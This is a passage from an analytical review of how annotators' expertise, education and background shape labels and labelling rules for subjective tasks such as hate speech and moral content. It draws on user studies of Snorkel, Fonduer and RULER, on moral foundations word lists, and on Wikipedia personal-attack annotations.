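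The main objection to the competence view is that nobody can certify the experts. Philosophers have doubted since Plato that moral experts exist. Even if they do, only people with moral expertise could check whether a supposed expert's advice on a hard case is correct, and they wouldn't need the advice. In medicine, by contrast, outsiders can at least count how many of a doctor's patients recover.

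Labelling projects rarely address this problem. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) notes that an "expert" in this field may be a specialist in language technology, an undergraduate with modest training, a member of the targeted group or a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice. These people could easily disagree about a reclaimed slur. Among the *MoReBench* experts, 74 per cent were men and 83 per cent came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A doctorate in moral philosophy is good evidence that someone can analyse a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they give each consideration the right weight.

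Some philosophers reply that people already defer to better-prepared moral judgement. Most of us trust our first reaction less than the opinion we form after learning the facts and thinking through the arguments, and moral philosophers have had more of this preparation than most people. Another reply is that much of the expertise is not about moral theory. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, written by practising clinical ethicists, notes that many ethical uncertainties in hospitals come from factual ones, such as whether a patient is capable of making a decision. They think that a clinical ethicist's competence does not depend on which moral theory is correct, and their own department employs people who hold rival theories.

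A labelling project could likewise test whether annotators know current slang, or can tell when a post quotes an insult to condemn it. Such tests would remove a lot of error, but they would not settle whether "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" is offensive, because the workers who disagreed about that tweet presumably all understood it.

*MoReBench* offers a third reply. It assesses the reasoning and leaves the conclusion open, accepting that several conclusions can be defensible. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for one course of action and another group argued for the alternative. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a statistically significant difference, so the scoring criteria do not seem to favour either conclusion. However, because experts wrote the arguments on both sides, the test could not detect a consideration that moral philosophers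 as a group tend to overlook. The approach also transfers poorly to training labels, because a label such as "harmful" is itself a conclusion.

### The perspectivist view

Perspectivists question the standard that others use to measure competence. The usual definition of reliable data assumes that labels follow a given standard, and Plank asks which one. Plank also prefers "human label variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the competing answers cannot all be right. Mistakes such as slips of attention still count as errors. But Plank argues that when annotators have done their best and several answers are plausible, the variation is information, and discarding it wastes data.

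In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) explain the variation using the concept of *positionality*, the way a person's social identity shapes their understanding of the world. Crowdsourcing platforms treat workers as interchangeable, so the values of whoever accepts the task enter the labels without being recorded. Denton and colleagues extend expertise to include lived experience. For example, women experience more sexual harassment online than men, which may help them recognise it. Such knowledge does not always depend on demographics. To interpret tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago, annotators needed to know the local language and how the gangs operated.

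Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make the most sweeping case in *The Consensus Trap*, based on a review of 346 papers. They argue that dataset creators produce "ground truth", rather than discover it, through their decisions about whom to recruit, what to ask and how to merge the answers, which makes the single correct label a "governance choice". In their view, majority voting silences minorities, and even unanimous answers may be misleading because workers who fear they won't be paid try to guess what the client wants. Munir and colleagues call this "performative alignment".

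Munir and colleagues' claim that majority voting typically yields a Western, white and male perspective goes further than the evidence. Women are the majority of crowd workers in the United States, according to Denton and colleagues, so a simple headcount would not always favour men. The argument for lived experience also contains a tension, because Munir and colleagues support it with a finding that people with direct experience of a subject label more accurately than paid crowd workers, and accuracy presupposes right answers. On tasks with right answers, they agree with the competence view that some labellers are better and disagree mainly about which ones.

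The perspectivist case is stronger where the standard itself is in dispute. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) distinguish statistical bias from prejudice. If a project treats the average label as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. An annotator from the community that a comment targets may know more about its context than the others, in which case the average label may reflect the others' prejudice.

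Perspectivists are also wary of training. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that training may raise agreement between annotators but remove meaningful differences in how they interpret speech. Its findings imply that, without such training, annotators will agree strongly about hate speech only if they are very similar. On this account, the high agreement among experts that supports the competence view could simply show that they have similar backgrounds or attended the same training.

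Perspectivists disagree about what to do with the varied labels. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak and a strong version. *Weak perspectivism* means collecting many opinions and then reducing them to one label, while *strong perspectivism* means keeping all the labels through training and testing the model.

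One weak method uses at least 12 annotators and discards every item without a statistically significant majority. At the usual 5 per cent level, at least ten of 12 annotators must agree. With only five annotators, even a unanimous vote would not be significant, because five coin flips all match about 6 per cent of the time. This method makes the majorities more trustworthy, but it removes the contested comments on which a minority's view would matter.

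*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines weak perspectivists as those who think that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it, and strong perspectivists as those who think that several answers can be valid and that correctness depends on the group. It lists Dawid and Skene's method, the ancestor of today's label models, under weak perspectivism. Weak perspectivism, defined this way, is hard to tell apart from the competence view, so the strong version is the real alternative.

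Critics ask whether every view then deserves weight. If annotators with sexist attitudes find misogynistic insults harmless, a project that keeps all labels will teach its model that this is one acceptable answer. Disagreement also does not prove that a question is subjective. Basile and colleagues cite low agreement in medicine, with kappas of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting reduced blood flow from recordings of brain activity, yet a patient's blood flow does not depend on the reader's perspective. Their open problems include how to separate subjectivity from error and when this is possible at all.

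Fleisig and colleagues accept that legitimate disagreement has limits and want researchers to state them. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". A project can remove careless annotators without removing dissenters by including control items with undisputed answers, or by showing the same item twice and checking for consistency. For the remaining disagreement, Fleisig and colleagues propose a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. Everyone's opinion matters when a community sets its own norms, whereas only people with medical training should label medical data. Denton and colleagues would also give priority to the communities that the finished model affects most.

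This is a sensible answer, but perspectivists then also have to decide whose judgement counts, and many have not yet done so. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of more than 110 works on modelling disagreement, finds that assessments of fairness in this field remain descriptive rather than normative. For example, a researcher can report that two groups label a comment differently without saying which label a moderation system should follow.

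### The task-design view

Annotators asked whether a post is hateful may not know whether to give their own opinion or apply a rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset creators must choose between the two. In *descriptive* labelling, annotators give their own view, answering questions such as "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" In *prescriptive* labelling, they apply a written standard, answering questions such as "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" In the study, annotators agreed far more when given detailed prescriptive guidelines (a kappa of 0.78) than when asked the descriptive question (0.20).

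Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior. A social media company needs labels that follow its content policy, so it should label prescriptively, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should label descriptively. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies both approaches to one task. It recommends guidelines that encode one specific belief for a moderation system, and suggests a looser definition of hate, with only three of the criteria, for descriptive labelling. If a project doesn't choose between the approaches, its labels neither represent the range of opinion nor apply one standard consistently.

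In a prescriptive project, the influence of annotators' background is a fault. Disagreement means that annotators have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the project should correct one or the other. In a descriptive project, that influence is part of what the labels are supposed to record, but it is difficult to recruit enough people from a defined population. Röttger and colleagues cite a study with 641 annotators that could cover only 15 examples. Agreement scores in a descriptive project measure at best how subjective the task is, not how good the annotators are.

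Harvey and colleagues develop the task-design view by treating labelling as a form of measurement. A team defines its concept, turns the definition into an instrument (the instructions and the list of possible labels), applies the instrument and checks the results. Each step can distort the labels before anyone's background affects them. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, including one who had annotated trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, so that researcher's team had to decide whether to label each sentence or each whole exchange. They chose the exchange because annotators agreed more when they labelled that way, so a stereotype repeated three times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition probably makes a stronger impression on a listener. Labelling whole exchanges would have had the same effect on the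 count whatever the annotators' backgrounds.

Harvey and colleagues define subjectivity as dependence on *implicit* values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions. As with ambiguous instructions, they suggest improving the instructions and the set of labels. Perspectivists would instead keep the variation in such cases.

By this standard, many collections of labelling rules are badly designed. If a rule's author has no agreed definition to work from, the rule applies that author's personal opinion, even though it looks prescriptive because it is written down and applies one criterion to every comment. A label model that merges rules from several such authors then mixes their opinions without representing any population. The most direct remedy would be for authors to agree on a definition before writing any rules. However, studies of prescriptive labelling have mostly used hand annotators, so its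 effect on rule authors is largely inferred.

The effect of this remedy depends on who writes the definition. A guideline that exempts cheerful swearing settles the dispute over "I love this shit!" in favour of the two workers who found it inoffensive. Annotators can then agree perfectly while applying a standard that many people reject. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose which belief to encode, and that the choice may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people take no part in it.

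They reply that people can at least read a written standard, dispute it and ask for changes, whereas a majority vote produces a standard that nobody has stated. Fleisig and colleagues similarly call for explicit decisions in place of implicit ones. But people can challenge guidelines this way only if they are published. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that became public in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them. Guidelines also have gaps that annotators can fill only with their own judgement, so Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work.

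The views differ least when an organisation has a policy and openly takes responsibility for it. Denton and colleagues accept that annotators may need to avoid relying on their lived experience when they label a dataset meant to capture a platform's policy. The views differ more on general-purpose datasets of "toxic" or "immoral" text, because no single organisation has an obvious right to define these words for everyone who will use the model.

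### Where the views make different predictions

Experiments cannot decide whose values a classifier ought to follow, but they can test some of the factual claims that each view relies on.

| Question | Competence view | Perspectivist view | Task-design view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do some authors write better rules? | Yes, whichever group supplies the test labels | The ranking of authors depends on the group that supplies the test labels | Differences shrink once authors share a precise definition |
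| Does education improve labels? | Yes, it reduces error | It moves labels towards the views of educated people | It helps mainly where the instructions leave gaps |
| How much does background explain? | Mainly how many errors people make | A substantial part of their stable judgements | Less than the items and the instructions do |
| Can a project correct a skew that reaches the model? | Yes, by giving more weight to better labellers | Only with labels from the people it left out | Yes, by relabelling under a better definition |

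To find out whether some authors write better rules for subjective tasks, researchers would have to score each author's rules against labels from several groups rather than a single reference set. If one author's rules scored highest against every group's labels, that would favour the competence view. Most experiments with rule authors use factual tasks, and a difference in skill on those may not carry over to judgements of rudeness or harm.

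The choice of reference labels creates a similar problem for education. If graduates supplied the reference labels, other graduates would probably match them better, and education would appear to improve labelling even if it had only changed people's opinions. Having annotators label the same items twice can help a little to separate opinion from carelessness. Someone with a settled opinion should give the same answer two weeks later, while a careless annotator often won't. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported how consistently annotators repeated their own answers. Repeated labelling also misses consistent errors, because a person who misunderstands a slang term will misunderstand it the same way both times.

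A weak effect of age or gender on labels would count against simple versions of perspectivism, in which demographic groups have distinct outlooks. It would not refute the version held by Fleisig and colleagues, who stress that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement and that other factors, such as whether a person considers toxic content online a problem, can predict labels well. Perspectivists could always attribute any remaining disagreement to experiences that nobody recorded. To make their claim testable, they would have to name the relevant experiences in advance and show that these predict new annotators' labels.

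*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) supports the perspectivists on whether a skew can be corrected. It examines the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a public dataset of hate speech. Three corrections applied after labelling all failed to recover a classifier's accuracy on contested posts, and the paper concludes that the affected communities need to be represented among the annotators. Three failed methods are not enough to support that conclusion, since another correction might work, particularly if enough people from those communities cast the original votes.

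## Who writes the most effective labelling rules

Searches found no study that varied the education, politics or culture of rule authors on a subjective task. The evidence on who writes good rules comes from a few small user studies of labelling software, mostly on tasks with a right answer. In the most detailed of these, the best authors had a master's degree or doctorate, strong programming skills and some experience of machine learning. This fits the competence view, but the study scored only 14 people, who wrote rules to find married couples in news articles. The closest equivalent for moral judgements is a set of word lists for detecting moral content, two written by experts and one derived from a crowd's work.

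### The Snorkel workshop

Ratner and colleagues ran their user study of Snorkel, first reported in 2017, at a two-day workshop for biomedical researchers. The organisers invited 15 people from 33 team applications, choosing those with a strong project proposal and little or no experience of Snorkel. Six had a bachelor's degree, four a master's and five a doctorate. All could program in Python, and 12 rated their Python as intermediate or better. Nine described themselves as beginners or newcomers to text mining.

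Participants wrote rules to determine whether a sentence from a news article described the two people it named as married, a task unrelated to biomedicine. On the first day, they had seven hours of classroom instruction, with four tutorials that contained skeleton code and a small set of labelled examples. They had two and a half hours in total to write their rules. One person declined to write any, which left 14 scores.

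For comparison, Ratner and colleagues trained models on 15 random samples of 2,500 hand labels each from Amazon Mechanical Turk. At ten seconds per label, each sample represents about seven hours of work, roughly the time a participant could have spent labelling by hand instead of attending the workshop.

| Source of the training labels | Average F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Seven hours of hand labelling (15 samples) | 20.9 | 11.7–29.5 |
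| Participants' rules (14 people) | 30.4 | 12.0–48.7 |
| Rules by Snorkel's own authors | 54.2 | – |

Eight of the 14 participants built models that matched or beat the hand-label models. Ratner and colleagues also report that rule authors built models 2.8 times faster, but this compares seven hours of hand labelling with two and a half hours of rule writing and excludes the time spent on instruction. Excluding it is fair for people who will write rules for many tasks. On their first task, with instruction included, rule authors spent about as long as a hand labeller.

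The hand-label scores also show roughly how much luck can affect a score. All 15 samples of 2,500 examples came from the same pool of labels, but the models' scores differed by up to 18 points depending on which sample they got. The participants' scores differed by up to 37 points. Rules label the whole collection rather than a small sample, so luck probably affected the participants' scores less, and much of their spread likely reflects real differences between authors. Still, a five-point gap between two participants may mean very little.

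### What the better rules had in common

The participants' rules were short and simple. The median participant wrote ten rules, the median rule was two lines long, and on average 58 per cent of a participant's rules did nothing but search for words or patterns. One rule voted "not married" if the text between the two names contained a word such as "son", "mother", "friend" or "business partner". Another voted "not married" if the sentence contained a phrase such as "played the husband", to exclude actors.

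According to Ratner and colleagues, the best strategy was to compile small sets of words that pointed to one answer or the other. The top scorers had several fairly accurate rules for "married" and one or two rules for "not married" that covered many examples. The lowest scorers' rules covered few of the "not married" examples. This is a common difficulty, because people find it less natural to describe what a married couple isn't.

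A lack of negative votes can make a classifier useless. Suppose that ten in every 100 pairs are married and an author's rules only vote "married". No pairs in the training data are then labelled unmarried, and the classifier may learn to answer "married" every time. Its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 about 0.18, or 18 on the scale in the table.

Broad rules are valuable even if they are not very accurate. Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, prove a lower limit on how often a label model is right, assuming that the rules err independently and that each is equally accurate on both classes. The limit suggests ranking rules by

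(2 × accuracy − 1) × coverage

where coverage is the share of examples on which a rule votes. A rule that is right 95 per cent of the time but votes on only 2 per cent of examples scores 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. A rule that is right 70 per cent of the time and votes on 40 per cent of examples scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, almost nine times as much.

In a project on harmful comments, the equivalent would be a keyword rule that votes HARMLESS on every comment without a listed insult, which would apply the author's idea of acceptable speech to a great many comments. The family-words rule from the workshop also makes mistakes, since it would vote "not married" on "Anna Lee, a mother of two, married Tom Reed". Any reader can see that this vote is wrong, but readers may disagree about whether a comment without listed insults is harmless. The habit that raised scores at the workshop could therefore give an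 author's personal views more influence on a moral task.

### The profile of the best authors

Ratner and colleagues compared the scores with four traits: education, Python skill, machine-learning experience and text-mining experience. The best performers had a master's or doctorate in any field, strong Python skills and intermediate to advanced machine-learning experience. Text-mining experience brought no benefit, even though the task was text mining.

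Many of the participants fit this profile. Nine of the 15 (60 per cent) had a master's or doctorate, and nine rated their machine-learning experience as intermediate or advanced. Ratner and colleagues describe the pattern without testing whether it could be due to chance. With 14 people, the correlation between a trait and the score must reach about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and comparing four traits makes a chance pattern more likely.

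The traits may also overlap. Someone with a doctorate in data mining has probably practised both Python and machine learning a lot, and the study is too small to separate these influences. Every participant also had a degree, could program and had submitted a strong research proposal, so the results can't show how graduates compare with people who never went to university.

A plausible explanation for the profile is that people with machine learning experience have learned that a classifier needs negative examples. Programming skill should help too. Snorkel's developers wrote rules similar to the participants' but more accurate, partly because their patterns matched the text better. If this explanation is right, the best rule writers knew more about the method, not about marriage. The finding on text mining is hard to reconcile with this, though, because text mining experience should teach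 some of the same lessons.

The study calls its participants subject-matter experts, but their expertise was in biomedicine. Knowing what a spouse is requires no special expertise, so the results provide little evidence about the value of expertise in the subject being labelled.

### What the same score would measure on a moral task

At the workshop, an "effective" rule was one that helped a classifier agree with the majority vote of three Mechanical Turk workers. This is a sensible standard for labelling marriages, because workers should read a wedding announcement the same way whatever their politics. On a moral task, the F1 score would partly measure how closely the rule author's opinions match those of the workers who happened to take the job.

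As an illustration, suppose that groups A and B each consider 30 of 100 comments harmful, but that only 15 of these are the same comments. One author from each group writes rules that perfectly reproduce the group's view. Three workers, drawn at random from a pool, then label each comment, and all of them vote in line with their own group. If two thirds of the pool belong to group A, the majority sides with group A on 20 out of 27 disputed comments, or 74 per cent. On average, the two authors' F1 scores would be as follows:

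| Workers who supply the test labels | Author from group A | Author from group B |
|---|---|---|
| All from group A | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two thirds from group A | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Half from each group | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All from group B | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When two thirds of the pool is from group A, the author from group A scores 24 points higher, although both authors are equally skilled. A project that used such scores to choose its rule authors would therefore choose more from group A. A lack of skill would also lower an author's scores, since an author whose pattern for "kill" also matches "skill" would lose points in every row. But scores from only one set of workers can't show whether an author is unskilled or merely disagrees with those workers.

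### Authors who don't know the subject

Wu, Hsiao and colleagues (2017), in *Fonduer*, deliberately recruited ten participants who knew basic Python but were not experts in electronics. The task was to find a transistor's maximum collector-emitter voltage, one of its safety limits, in manufacturers' data sheets. After a 20-minute introduction, each participant spent 30 minutes labelling by hand and 30 minutes writing rules. Half started with the rules, so that practice and fatigue would not favour either method.

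The average F1 was 0.26 with hand labels and 0.49 with rules, after Wu and colleagues excluded two of the ten participants as outliers. Much of the advantage came from the number of labels. In half an hour, participants labelled an average of 285 candidate answers by hand, while their rules, about seven per person, labelled 19,075.

Most of the rules (58.5 per cent) used information from tables, such as the words in the same row or column as a number. A person can match a number to a row heading without knowing any electronics. The study shows that novices' rules can outperform novices' hand labels, but no electronics engineers took part, so it does not show how much expertise would have added. Novices also had an advantage that they would lack on a moral task, because the manufacturer had printed the right answer on the data sheet and they only had to find it.

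### Authors who don't write code

On subjective tasks, requiring rule authors to program could matter mainly because it limits who can write rules. If programmers differ from the wider population in education, age or gender, rule authors will too.

*Data Programming by Demonstration* (Evensen and Choi, 2020) describes RULER, a system for creating labelling rules without writing code. The user highlights words in a document, groups them with similar words and chooses a label. The software then suggests rules for the user to accept or reject. For example, a user who highlights "book" and "great" in a favourable review might be offered a rule that votes "positive" whenever "book" comes before any word on the user's list of positive adjectives.

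Ten programmers with an average of 12 years' experience tried both RULER and hand-written Snorkel rules. They had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, detecting spam in YouTube comments and judging whether Amazon reviews were positive. The resulting classifiers did not differ significantly in F1, precision, recall or accuracy, though a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference. Participants found RULER easier to use and Snorkel more expressive.

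Everyone in the study could program, because Evensen and Choi wanted a fair comparison with Snorkel. The result suggests that experienced programmers can write rules almost as well without code. It does not show whether people who can't program would write equally good rules with RULER, which matters more for a project that wants a wider range of authors.

Boecking and colleagues have software write the rules and ask people only to judge them. For text, their system creates rules such as "if the review contains 'superb', label it positive" from every word that is neither very rare nor very common. A person says whether a proposed rule is useful, meaning more accurate than chance on the examples it labels. The system uses the answers to choose which rules to propose next.

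Nine people with a computer science background judged rules for Amazon product reviews and film reviews. After about 100 judgements, the final classifiers performed nearly as well as those built with a simulated judge that knew every rule's true accuracy. At the average speeds in the study, 200 judgements took about 28 minutes for the product reviews and 20 minutes for the film reviews. Labelling individual reviews to get equally good classifiers would have taken about an hour and 45 minutes for the products and nearly seven hours for the films.

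A person's background affects writing rules differently from judging them, because a rule's author has to think of the right words first. Boecking and colleagues give the example of online posts about atheism. The name "Salman Rushdie" is a good clue to the topic, but an author may think of it only after happening to read a post that mentions him. Similarly, an author can't list slang insults they have never come across. A system that proposes rules drawn from the data could show the author these insults, along with some comments that contain them.

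The decision to accept or reject a rule still depends on the person's own judgement. A review has a fairly clear right answer, because the reviewer also gave the product or film a rating. Boecking and colleagues also chose their text tasks so that most English speakers could give sensible feedback, which makes differences in background less likely to matter. If the system proposed "shit" as a sign of a harmful comment, the rule's "true accuracy" would depend on whose labels counted as true. (Writing a prompt for a language model, which a later section covers, lowers the programming barrier further and leaves the same problem.)

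### Moral word lists as labelling rules

Psychologists were writing something close to labelling rules for moral content before the term "weak supervision" existed. They work mainly with moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To detect these in large text collections, researchers count words from a list that assigns each word to a foundation. Each entry is in effect a keyword rule. For example, "deceive" can count as a vote for loyalty, because that foundation also covers betrayal.

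Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, compare the three lists that researchers use most:

| List | Size | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) | Nearly 600 words | A small group of researchers |
| MFD 2.0 | Over 2,000 words | Researchers, who added similar words with the help of software |
| Extended MFD (eMFD) | About 3,200 words | Several hundred crowd workers, through the passages they highlighted |

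The expert lists came from very few people. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, a study of Japanese Twitter users, notes that two of MFD 2.0's creators selected its moral words. The eMFD's creators instead recruited 854 people in the United States, and 557 completed the work. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) explain in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* that the recruitment aimed to match the population in gender and politics, so that the list would not reflect the intuitions of a small, homogeneous group.

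For each news article, a crowd worker was randomly assigned one foundation and highlighted every passage that seemed to express it, rather than choosing words directly. A word's weight for a foundation is the share of its appearances that workers looking for that foundation highlighted. If workers looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its weight for care would be 0.8. A word can have weights for all five foundations, whereas the expert lists assign most words to only one.

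Moral expertise does not seem to lead people to the same words. Nguyen and colleagues found that the two expert lists share only 281 words, which is 47.5 per cent of the first list and 13.8 per cent of the second. Of the words in the eMFD, 89.5 per cent appear in neither expert list. Differences in length explain part of the low overlap, but more than half of the words in the first expert list are missing from the second, which is later and several times as long.

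Nguyen and colleagues tested the lists on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled by hand. They measured AUC, the probability that a method scores a random text with a given foundation higher than a random text without it. Guessing yields 0.5. Newer lists tended to do better than older ones on all three kinds of text, and the crowd's list generally did best. However, all the lists did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A simple classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and Mformer, a language model that Nguyen and colleagues trained for the task, scored between 0.83 and 0.85. On a separate collection of everyday moral rules of thumb, the word lists were often barely better than chance.

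The lists differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that crowds write better moral rules than experts. MFD 2.0 tended to beat the original MFD even though researchers chose the words for both, so its greater length or the software's additions must have helped. The eMFD is longer still and uses graded weights. It also had an advantage on the news sentences, because the test labels came from the same highlights that its creators had used to build it. But the same ranking appeared on tweets and Reddit comments, which that advantage doesn't explain.

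The paper that introduced the eMFD tested the lists differently, using each one to predict how often people shared 1,607 news articles on Facebook. The eMFD explained 2.9 per cent of the variation, about four times as much as the MFD (0.8 per cent) or MFD 2.0 (0.7 per cent). Those earlier figures are very low, however, and people share articles for many reasons that have nothing to do with morality.

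### Traces of the authors in the lists

Nguyen and colleagues also found signs of the experts' assumptions. MFD 2.0 links "father" with authority and "mother" with care. The researchers scored posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. With both expert lists, posts that mention a mother scored higher on care. With MFD 2.0, posts that mention a father scored higher on authority and lower on care.

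The lists are a likelier cause of this bias than a real tendency for posts about mothers to be more concerned with care, because Mformer, which learned from human labels of whole texts, did not show the same bias. This is good evidence that rule authors' assumptions can enter moral labels and affect every text that contains a common word. It doesn't show which part of the authors' background, if any, produced the assumption, since nobody compared lists written by people of different genders or cultures.

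The choice of list can also change a study's conclusions. An earlier analysis of the same forum used MFD 2.0 and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent in posts about family and marriage. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, they found that only loyalty was prominent in those posts.

The crowd's list isn't neutral either. The workers all came from the United States and read articles from American and international news outlets, published between November 2016 and January 2017. The creators excluded any article that contained no word from the original MFD, so the experts' list helped determine what the crowd saw. The researchers also chose the five categories, so the crowd supplied words for a theory it had not chosen. The same is true of *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025), which used the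 same annotation platform to build a crowd-sourced list based on a different theory, in which morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation.

A mixed crowd can also hide disagreement. Mokhberian and colleagues discuss a tweet that celebrates the arrest of six police officers over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who died after his arrest in Baltimore. They say the tweet's moral labels depend on whether annotators support the police's actions. If half the workers highlight a word as a sign of a moral foundation and the other half don't, the word gets a weight of 0.5. It would get the same weight if every worker highlighted it half the time, depending on the context.

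Some evidence suggests that politics made little difference to this list. The sample leaned slightly to the left, but the creators found no significant differences when they checked whether this had affected the highlights. However, the workers only had to recognise that a passage was *about* authority or care. They did not have to judge who was right, which is where political differences seem most likely to matter.

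### How to test rule authors on a moral task

A more direct test would be to build separate rules from the judgements of different groups. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* describes a possible starting point, an experiment that used a set of words to compare liberals' and conservatives' concepts of morality, with 251 participants in the United States. Researchers could turn each side's words into keyword rules, train one classifier on each set of rules, and score both classifiers against each group's labels.

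Comparing the two sets of scores would test the competence view against the perspectivist view. Giving half the authors in each group a precise definition of harm before they start would also test the task-design view.

All authors would need to use the same tool, ideally one that requires no code, so that differences in programming skill aren't mistaken for differences in moral outlook. The study would also need many more people than the workshops had. It would need about 64 authors in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them, whereas Ratner and colleagues scored 14 people in total.

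## Whether education and expertise make subjective labels better

The best rule authors at the Snorkel workshop had a master's degree or doctorate, but their task was to identify married couples, which has right answers. For subjective tasks, the evidence on education and expertise comes from people who label by hand. Some researchers got better classifiers from experts' labels, while others did so from the labels of people who had not gone beyond high school. These results are easier to reconcile when we consider whose labels each team used as the standard.

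### Who counts as an expert

The claim that experts label hate speech better often rests on Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), in which the experts were feminist and anti-racism activists and the amateurs were crowd workers. According to *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020), Waseem's classifiers performed better when trained on the experts' labels than on the amateurs'. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports that the amateurs also agreed less with one another than the experts did and were more likely to call a post hate speech.

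Both results fit the competence view. But activists who share a theory of sexism will also label consistently, and consistent labels are easier for a classifier to predict, whether or not anyone else accepts the theory. The activists probably had similar politics too. Comparing them with crowd workers therefore varies both knowledge and political outlook, so it can't show which improved the classifiers.

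*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares annotators from the group that a post targets with annotators from outside it. Like the amateurs, who tended to flag more, the outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Some outsiders may have mistaken a reclaimed slur for an attack. But they gave lower ratings than members did to content about Asian people. If membership of the targeted group counts as expertise, a lack of expertise can raise or lower toxicity ratings.

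*Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) used a quite different group of experts, ten law students in their early to mid twenties, who judged whether posts violated legal definitions of hate speech. Legal training is clearly useful for this task because the definitions are written down. But a law student and a feminist activist could label the same insult differently while both using their expertise, since the student is judging whether the law forbids it and the activist is judging whether it demeans women.

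### Labels from people with less schooling

To measure the effect of education directly, Al Kuwatly and colleagues used Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as containing a personal attack or not. The full collection has 115,864 comments and 4,053 workers, of whom 2,190 had given demographic details. The researchers divided these workers into those with at most a high-school education and those with a higher qualification.

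They kept only the 3,968 comments that at least six people from each group had labelled, and used 3,174 of them for training and 794 for testing. Every comment then received three labels: one from six less educated annotators, one from six more educated annotators, and one from a mixed panel of three and three. For each kind of label, the researchers trained 20 classifiers, drawing annotators at random each time. The average F1 scores were as follows:

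| Source of the training labels | Tested on labels from the less educated | Tested on labels from the more educated | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most high school | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
| Above high school | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Mixed | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.850 |

In the middle column, the classifier trained on the less educated group's labels predicted the more educated group's judgements better than the classifier trained on the more educated group's own labels, by 0.861 to 0.830. This is surprising if the groups simply had different views of what an attack is, because each group's labels should then train the best classifier for predicting that group. The result is equally hard to explain if education reduces error.

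Agreement within the two groups was almost identical, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the less educated annotators and 0.48 for the more educated, so a difference in consistency can't explain much.

A lower threshold for calling something an attack is a more promising explanation. Classifiers trained on the less educated group's labels had notably higher *sensitivity* (or recall), the share of attacks they detected. Their *specificity*, the share of harmless comments they correctly left unflagged, was about the same as the other classifiers'. A classifier trained on few examples of a rare category tends to predict that category too seldom. If the less educated annotators labelled more borderline comments as attacks, training on their labels would have made the classifier predict attacks more often. That could have improved its scores on everyone's labels even if these annotators were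 no more perceptive than the others.

A small loss of specificity would be hard to see on a chart. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are attacks, and a classifier that flags more comments increases sensitivity from 75 to 85 per cent but reduces specificity from 97 to 96 per cent. It catches 20 more attacks and raises eight more false alarms, so F1 rises from 0.80 to 0.85.

Checking this explanation requires knowing how often each group used the label "attack". Al Kuwatly and colleagues report agreement, F1, sensitivity and specificity, but not that figure. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make the comparison. It compares each group's hate speech labels with everyone else's on the same posts. A score from −1 to +1, based only on the labels that differ, shows whether the group flags less hate or more. Neither side's labels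 are assumed to be correct, so the score measures the difference between their thresholds but not which threshold is better.

Language could also explain part of the education gap. Classifiers trained on native English speakers' labels scored 0.816 on mixed labels, against 0.764 for those trained on non-native speakers' labels. This difference is larger than the one for education, and again sensitivity was higher while specificity changed little. Annotators over 30 produced better classifiers than younger ones, while gender made no significant difference. Al Kuwatly and colleagues analysed each trait separately. If the more educated workers were more often non-native speakers, for example, some of the apparent effect of education would come from their command of English.

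### What the significance test covers

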